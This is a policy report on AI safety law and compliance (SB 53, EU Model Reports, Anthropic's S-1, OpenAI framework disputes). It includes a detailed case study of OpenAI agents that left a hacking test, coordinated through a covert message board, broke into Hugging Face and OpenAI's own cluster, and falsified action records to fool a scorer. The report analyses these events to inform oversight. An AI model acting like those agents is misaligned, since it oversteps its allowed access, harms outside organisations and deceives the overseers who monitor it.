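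Arguments since then have mostly been about which releases count as new and what a report has to cover. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. Google later added that it had run further tests, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along,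 which is plausible, though the inference comes from Google's accuser.

This kind of dispute can arise because the law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A developer therefore has a lot of influence over when its next report is due.

Publishing a result also doesn't guarantee that the company acts on it. xAI's August 2025 framework already contained its 50% limit on lying. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that a dishonest coding agent is arguably more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot because it acts with less supervision. Grok 4.1 Thinking later scored 49%, just under the limit.

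### What goes into a Model Report

In a Model Report, a company has to argue to the AI Office that its model's systemic risks are acceptable, and hand over the evidence. The Code of Practice sets out the contents in some detail:

- a description of the model's design, training, abilities and tendencies, the principles it should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the company gives it);
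- how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models;
- why the company considers the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it has left, and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail;
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outside evaluators or governments influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, how testers drew out the model's abilities, and a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards;
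- the safeguards and their limitations;
- reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for not using outside evaluators;
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and what will change as a result.

Several of these items are central to alignment research. A company must describe what its model tends to do as well as what it can do. It must also report when it uses a model to check other models. A misaligned checker could hide faults in the models it checks. Samwald and colleagues give examples of limitations, such as that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify, and that reasoning that is harder for people to read weakens any monitor that depends on reading it. If one transcript materially changes how the company understands a risk, the company must send it to the AI Office along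 with the random samples.

A compliance officer could assemble such a report but could not write most of it, because the justification for accepting the risk is a technical argument. The company must also state in advance what would prove that argument wrong. If it argues that its model is safe because the model cannot evade the company's monitors, then evidence that the model can would prove the argument wrong, and someone has to watch for that evidence after the launch.

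The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the company named in advance has come about;
- the model's abilities or tendencies have changed, or it has gained new tools or more computing power to work with;
- people are using it in materially different ways, or building it into different systems;
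- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- new evidence suggests that the earlier tests were a poor guide to real behaviour, or that the assessment was otherwise materially wrong.

The Code's rules on changes in tools and use address one of the ownership gaps described at the start, in which researchers test a model and a product team later gives it wider permissions. If the change is deliberate and material, the company must reassess the risks and update the Model Report before it offers the new version to customers. Someone on the product team therefore has to tell the people responsible for the report before the change goes live. The Code doesn't specify how, and a company could easily fail at this step.

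Near misses are harder to handle because they require judgement. The Code includes them among the grounds for an update but does not specify how close the miss must have been. A strict reading would require a new report after every near miss, but a company would probably read it more loosely and ask whether the event damaged its argument. The company must also review its whole framework if the near miss probably means that at least one model poses unacceptable risks. California has no equivalent. SB 53 requires a transparency report at release but does not expressly require a developer to revise it when researchers later learn something worrying. However, a developer that repeats a claim it now knows to be false could break the ban on misleading statements.

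Even if nothing has gone wrong, a company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as at least as safe as a reference model. Each update must include a changelog that gives reasons for the changes. The public sees much less, because a company has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The most complete evidence about a model's alignment may therefore be in a confidential file at the AI Office, and its value depends on whether the office has staff who can judge the arguments in it.

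### The confidential summary for California

The internal-use summary is the least defined of the four documents. SB 53 specifies who receives it and how often, but not what it must contain. A company could send ten pages on a model's attempts to get around its monitors, or one paragraph reporting that it had assessed the risk and found it low. The law's redaction rules cover only documents that companies publish, not the summary, but a company can already leave material out of the summary because it chooses the contents.

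The public is unlikely to learn much from these internal-use summaries, even indirectly. From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but the statute does not extend that report to the summaries. If a company reported something like the altered log in a summary, only a small group of officials could know whether it had described the problem candidly. Anthropic's Risk Reports and the section on internal deployment in OpenAI's card are better sources for outsiders, but both companies wrote them largely by choice.

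### Anthropic's warnings to investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement (an S-1) with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The statement must describe the material risks to the investment, and investors can sue if it contains a material falsehood or omits something important. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages deal with risk factors. SpaceX used 38 pages for its risk factors. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

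Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are alignment findings in legal language. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of future models. Anthropic also told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". This is a serious concern for compliance officers who rely on alignment scores to approve launches.

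The length of the section is weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is. Because omissions can lead to lawsuits, lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of, mostly as something that "could" happen. Readers disagree about the tone. Nolan calls the disclosures perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic downplays the danger and treats alignment as a mostly ordinary engineering problem. They are probably using different standards. The warnings are extreme for a technology company, but they may seem mild to someone who remembers that Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

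Securities law also affects which harms a company describes and how. Several of the passages Ortutay quotes end with the possible effect on Anthropic's business. A model that misleads thousands of customers in small ways might never become material to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should have to write a second prospectus about the risks to everyone else. The system card is currently the closest equivalent, but SB 53 requires far less than a prospectus contains.

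When a listed company reports its finances, it follows accounting rules written by an independent board, and an outside auditor checks the figures. Gallagher would like something similar for AI safety, because a company that sets itself a weak standard will usually pass an audit against it. She cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments would define the outcomes they want and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. The policy writer Dean Ball, however, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument has some force for alignment in particular, where researchers still disagree about how to test for deception, but it is a weaker reason not to standardise simpler items, such as how many transcripts a company reviewed and how it chose them.

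### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 arose from OpenAI's decision to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI uses three kinds of test to judge whether a model has reached that level: hacking puzzles, exploitation of known types of flaw in web applications, and complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but solved none of the challenges in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios from the security firm Irregular. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out and would treat the model as High.

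OpenAI described its protections against misuse at length, but The Midas Project alleged that it had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that the Preparedness Framework also requires at this level for large-scale internal use. OpenAI's own account gave the group evidence for this claim. The company had been monitoring internal use for five months, but the monitor read transcripts afterwards, so it could not stop a model in the middle of doing harm. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks.

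OpenAI argued that it did not owe those safeguards. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards before internal use of any model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, basing its conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

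Critics attacked both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same conclusion. OpenAI had also conceded in the card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, the ability on which its argument depended. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. This evidence does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it is a reason to be less confident than OpenAI was that the model lacked it.

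The group's complaint about timing is the hardest to answer, because it holds even if OpenAI's reading of the wording is right. The company could have corrected the framework before the release. In its November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI had predicted that its models would soon cross the High threshold in cybersecurity, so it had about three months' notice that these provisions would apply. SB 53 made the framework binding during that time. Checking the text of a promise just before it takes legal effect is ordinary compliance work, while working out which safeguards a particular level of hacking skill calls for is a job for researchers. The public record doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI was responsible for coordinating the two tasks.

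SB 53 has no rule for reading an unclear framework. Its good-faith exemption might protect what OpenAI wrote about its own compliance, but the separate duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. If a court decided that the text did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would not obviously excuse OpenAI, though it might reduce the penalty. It is also unclear whether the note in the system card was a material change to the framework. OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what it had always meant and promised to make the framework more explicit later. If a system card can settle what a framework means on the day of a release, a company can interpret its own rules when it most wants a particular answer.

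The dispute may also discourage caution. OpenAI could have avoided the accusation by deciding that uncertain evidence did not justify a High rating. Anthropic's old policy created a similar incentive. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying there was an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities, although Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Once a rating has legal consequences, the researchers who propose it can expect more questions from lawyers, and borderline results become harder to report honestly.

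No authority has publicly ruled on the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation when Fortune asked in February. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, but attributed the rewrite to a months-long breakout by OpenAI's agents, not to the complaint.

In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about missing documents. It said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 ties the contents of a transparency report to the assessments a company conducts under its framework. OpenAI added loss of control to its compliance framework in May, which may have made a voluntary part of the system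 card mandatory.

California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, so it is unlikely to determine what the company's framework required in February. It could still establish how closely a company's public assurances must match what its researchers know.

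## A case study: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. Because OpenAI, outside investigators and California officials have since described it in detail, more is publicly known about how the company and then the legal system dealt with it than is known about most alignment failures.

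### Warnings in May and June

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the full extent of their hacking ability. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of steps on their own. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access and no approved way for agents on different tasks to communicate, but the agents shared one service, which supplied software packages.

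Agents began misusing that service during training, weeks before the July test. On 12 May one of them left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). More notes followed, and by 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the service. In late May an internal team noticed message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.

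On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage. On 5 July security staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier.

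### The attack and its discovery

By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for its internal systems and copied four private code repositories.

The agents broke into Hugging Face to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they kept looking for a way around that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

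Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One paused after reasoning that its instructions covered a test target, not the real Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first carried on as if someone with authority had approved. A few refused to take part. OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training, which had rewarded some agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

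Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. In a blog post on the early documents, Willison (2026) notes that the company did not yet know which model was responsible. A scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later told California legislators that safeguards on leading commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's staff from analysing the attack data, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead. OpenAI had turned off similar protections against misuse for its own test.

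OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, six days after the main attack ended, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert as agents were taking over one of the company's own research clusters. The next day the two companies found they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on 21 July.

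OpenAI could probably have caught this earlier. It already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

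### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

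The researchers also found that agents had studied how to falsify the records of their own actions so that the scorer would believe they had earned their flags honestly. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. OpenAI's technical report, however, found no case in which such an attempt changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, and little evidence that agents tried to fool human reviewers. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and the difference could matter legally.

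METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it noted any redaction important to its conclusions. The researchers also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings.

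The limits on scope matter more for the question of who was responsible. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later attack on its own systems. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had investigated and fixed the problem. METR's report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did but very weak evidence about which employees should have stopped them. For that, the public depends mostly on OpenAI's own account. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, but the company chose which ones to make.

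In September, Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

### Applying SB 53's four definitions

Three of California's four definitions of a critical safety incident clearly don't fit. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured, and no one has reported any injuries from the attack. Loss of control has the same condition, so it doesn't apply either, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The third definition, harm from a catastrophic risk, can include an attack by unsupervised models, but nothing published suggests deaths or damage on the scale the law requires.

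The fourth definition comes much closer to fitting. It requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Falsified records are deceptive, and the agents were trying to mislead a system that OpenAI ran. A lawyer for the company could reply that a scorer only marks a test and controls nothing, and that the falsifications didn't affect the logs that mattered. The agents did get past real access controls, but breaking through a control doesn't always involve deceiving someone.

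The deception must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the condition that Arnold and Llerena considered hardest to meet. OpenAI's own statements make it easier to meet, because the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models could now cause loss-of-control incidents. But these statements fall short of proving that fifty deaths had become materially more likely, and OpenAI could argue that the agents were narrowly focused on a test score.

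State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI had not met the threshold. Snow did not explain which of the four definitions officials had considered, and acknowledged that the state's information came from voluntary disclosures.

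The discussion that day focused on deaths and damage. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. That summary omits deception, the only definition with a realistic chance of applying. METR published its evidence of falsified records sixteen days later. In September the office told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every cyber incident at an AI company, which is true but leaves open whether the law covered this one.

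### Whether the law excludes such tests

Some early coverage gave a different reason why OpenAI had no duty to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the statute "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The exclusion is narrower than that, because it applies only to the deception definition and covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls.

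ExploitGym measures hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, it is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a given flaw, not whether it can get the answer some other way. An agent that falsifies its record to hide its cheating does something the designers did not want and spoils their measurement. On this reading, the exclusion would not apply.

A court might, however, reasonably decide that the test was designed to provoke attempts to get around security, because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards and prompted its models to pursue advanced attacks. But the agents' assigned targets were pieces of test software. If the exclusion also covered an attack on OpenAI's own systems, it would exempt nearly anything a model does during a hacking test. Even that broad reading would not cover the agents' first messages and internet access in May, because those began in training.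 The May events are a weaker example of deception, though, since leaving notes for other agents does not by itself mislead anyone.

The condition about catastrophic risk gives the state a better defence than the exclusion does. If the deception definition did apply, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered the incident. The fifteen days would end on 4 August if counted from 20 July, or on 12 July, in the middle of the attack on Hugging Face, if counted from the alert on 27 June. However, what staff knew in June would have been a much weaker basis for a report.

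The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, has a broader exclusion. It would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would probably have exempted the Hugging Face attack. Its sponsors had cited that attack as an example of the danger, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

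### The dispute over the "Critical" level

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development if a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

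*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) collected the critics' views four days after the disclosure. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed that a plain reading supported this. But he pointed out that the framework refers to flaws of all severity levels, and the attack on Hugging Face may not have involved the most severe ones, such as those that give control over the core of an operating system.

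According to OpenAI's later report, agents did gain that kind of control over one of OpenAI's own machines on 19 July, but they used a flaw that was already public, so this does not satisfy the first route. The second route looks more plausible. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", and nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target. The company could still argue that hundreds of agents pooling their work reveal little about what the model can do alone. That would be technically fair, but it would also suggest that the framework measures the wrong thing.

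OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had reached the Critical level. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 28 July OpenAI said it would also take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the framework. In its 26 August summary of the findings, OpenAI described the July model as highly capable but did not rate it. It said its forthcoming Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", and it had already paused some internal work on Astra.

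OpenAI did much of what a Critical rating would have required. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and it later kept its largest planned training run on hold. But a Critical rating would also have committed the company to resuming only once its safeguards met the Critical standard. Because the pause is voluntary, OpenAI decides for itself when it has done enough to resume.

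Johnson also returned to the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI had argued that it needed safeguards against misalignment only for models that could work independently over long periods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days, so OpenAI would find it very hard to repeat that defence. It might instead say that the framework covers large-scale internal use and that a test doesn't count. A compliance officer reading the framework in June would have needed to know whether it does. The tests were large, with tens of thousands of agents in a single set of experiments.

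### OpenAI's request and the letters from Congress

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web reports that the company defined the incidents narrowly, limiting them to conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

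That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well but leaves out much of what came before. The message board, the falsified records and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster did not, by themselves, compromise anyone else's secrets. If California adopted the definition and based a reporting duty on it, officials would hear about a model that had harmed an outsider but might not hear about one that had deceived only its developer, which is the earlier and more useful warning. OpenAI's proposal on cybersecurity would help somewhat, because it aims to stop models from getting around internal controls.

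Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, suspects that the proposal could also protect OpenAI from competition. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that if the rules eventually applied to smaller companies, the cost of extra staff and monitoring would create a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI had warned the governor in 2025 that young companies often cannot absorb compliance costs. By late August it was requiring similar monitoring of its most capable models, so a legal requirement would have added little to its costs.

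The suspicion is reasonable, but whether it proves right depends on details that lawmakers control. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and any new duties could be limited in the same way. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be necessary whatever OpenAI's motives are.

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). They asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own incidents. Such letters cannot compel an answer, and Mission Local reported in September that congressional demands for OpenAI's records had achieved little.

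### Anthropic's comparable incidents

Anthropic began the transcript search described earlier only after OpenAI's disclosure. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told the California hearing that in the first three incidents Claude had not escaped from a sandbox, because an outside contractor had left the internet connection open. The organisations Claude attacked had names very similar to those of the fictional targets in the test.

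The deception definition in SB 53 fits these cases much less well than it fits OpenAI's. Claude mostly did the task Anthropic had set, but against the wrong targets, and Anthropic had wrongly told it that it had no internet access. One of the models was not a frontier model, so it may fall outside the law. Guru suggested that legislators might need to reconsider the threshold, since less capable models can now do real damage.

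The division of work between Anthropic and its contractor looks like a problem of unclear responsibility, which Guru called a miscommunication. Each side may have assumed the other was checking the connection, but this is an inference, because the testimony does not specify who had agreed to check it. Anthropic halted the tests, told the affected organisations and resumed only evaluations without open internet access. Its alignment and safety teams then began building monitors for any future test that needs the internet.

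### Sorting the failures into gaps

The easiest gap to establish is one of definition. State officials saw no duty to report the attack. They may have read the definition of deception too narrowly, but a law that leaves this much doubt about such a serious event has a gap in practice. OpenAI had a similar problem internally. In its technical report, it admits that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident.

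The evidence for an information gap is nearly as strong and comes from OpenAI itself. One team saw the agents' messages in late May, responders recognised the message board on 27 June, and the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about it. Better communication might not have prevented the attack, because those leaders could still have judged the risk acceptable, but they would at least have known that rebuilding the service dealt with only part of the problem.

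It is less clear whether anyone was responsible for the risk. OpenAI is now writing rules on when to escalate misaligned behaviour, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The need for such rules suggests that not everyone understood these matters before. But on-call staff did decide on 27 June to let the test continue, so the company may have assigned the risk to people who misjudged it. OpenAI has also not said whether anyone was responsible for extending its monitors to evaluations, where they were missing. Only an investigation of the company's organisation could settle whether anyone was responsible, and METR had agreed not to conduct one.

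OpenAI's account mentions lawyers only in the response to the attack, when outside counsel brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts. It does not say whether compliance staff heard about the signs in May and June. Under the EU Code, the events of 27 June might have counted as a near miss that called for an updated Model Report, but someone in compliance would first have had to know about them. OpenAI's new protocol assigns responsibility for several decisions, including notifying affected parties. The published list does not include reporting to regulators, although the company's existing incident plan already provides for analysis of regulatory reporting.

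## What staff and whistleblowers report

The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack do not identify who at OpenAI was responsible for the risk or establish whether compliance staff heard the early warnings. Employees could answer such questions, and some have publicly described how their companies treat safety work. Their accounts need careful reading because people who leave after a quarrel are more likely to speak than people who leave on good terms, and most staff never speak publicly.

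Confidentiality agreements also remove much of the detail. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter about the risks of AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few specifics. They blamed their confidentiality agreements, which is plausible, but readers can't weigh undisclosed evidence. Companies also have reasons not to explain a dismissal publicly in detail, since doing so could violate the person's privacy or invite a lawsuit.

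Some disputes are about motive, which outsiders can rarely check. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Either account could be true, and her opposition to the plan doesn't show that OpenAI fired her for it. An account deserves more weight when documents support it or the company admits part of it.

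### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Vox reported in May 2024 that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to forfeit most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless it bound both sides.

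The two sides therefore agree that the clause existed and disagree mainly about what the company's leaders knew. A contract like this can affect alignment research even if no lawyer reads an evaluation, because it discourages the people who know a model best from discussing its faults after they leave.

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Fortune reported, citing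 unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. OpenAI could settle whether it did by publishing its allocation records. No law required OpenAI to keep the promise, so a compliance officer would have had no reason to check.

The June letter, titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asked companies for four commitments:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
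- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support for open criticism by staff;
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them much, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were unregulated. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the company also pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The reply did not address the fourth request, which was to let staff disclose some confidential information in public.

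In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower awards and get the company's permission before giving information to regulators. Federal securities rules forbid companies from impeding such reports, so this complaint, unlike Leike's, alleged a breach of law. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a US senator asked OpenAI that August for records of changes to its agreements and of staff requests to disclose information.

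OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, that April. He said he sent the board a memo about the danger of espionage after a major security incident, and that human resources gave him an official warning for it. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI also questioned him about the team's loyalty to the company. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was that he had shared a document with three outside researchers, but that he had removed the sensitive material first. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

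OpenAI improved its reporting channels. It opened the anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* describes the new Safety and Security Committee as an attempt to address concerns about the company's safety practices. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns.

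Its safety teams kept changing, however. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automatically generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The work may have continued, but OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months earlier, names the head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes to it. If that post disappeared with the team, OpenAI had to reassign the responsibility and update the framework, which SB 53 makes binding.

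### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

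Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out.

Wang says OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive "within minutes".

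Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misconduct. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their joint letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni had the support of board members and executives for this work, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

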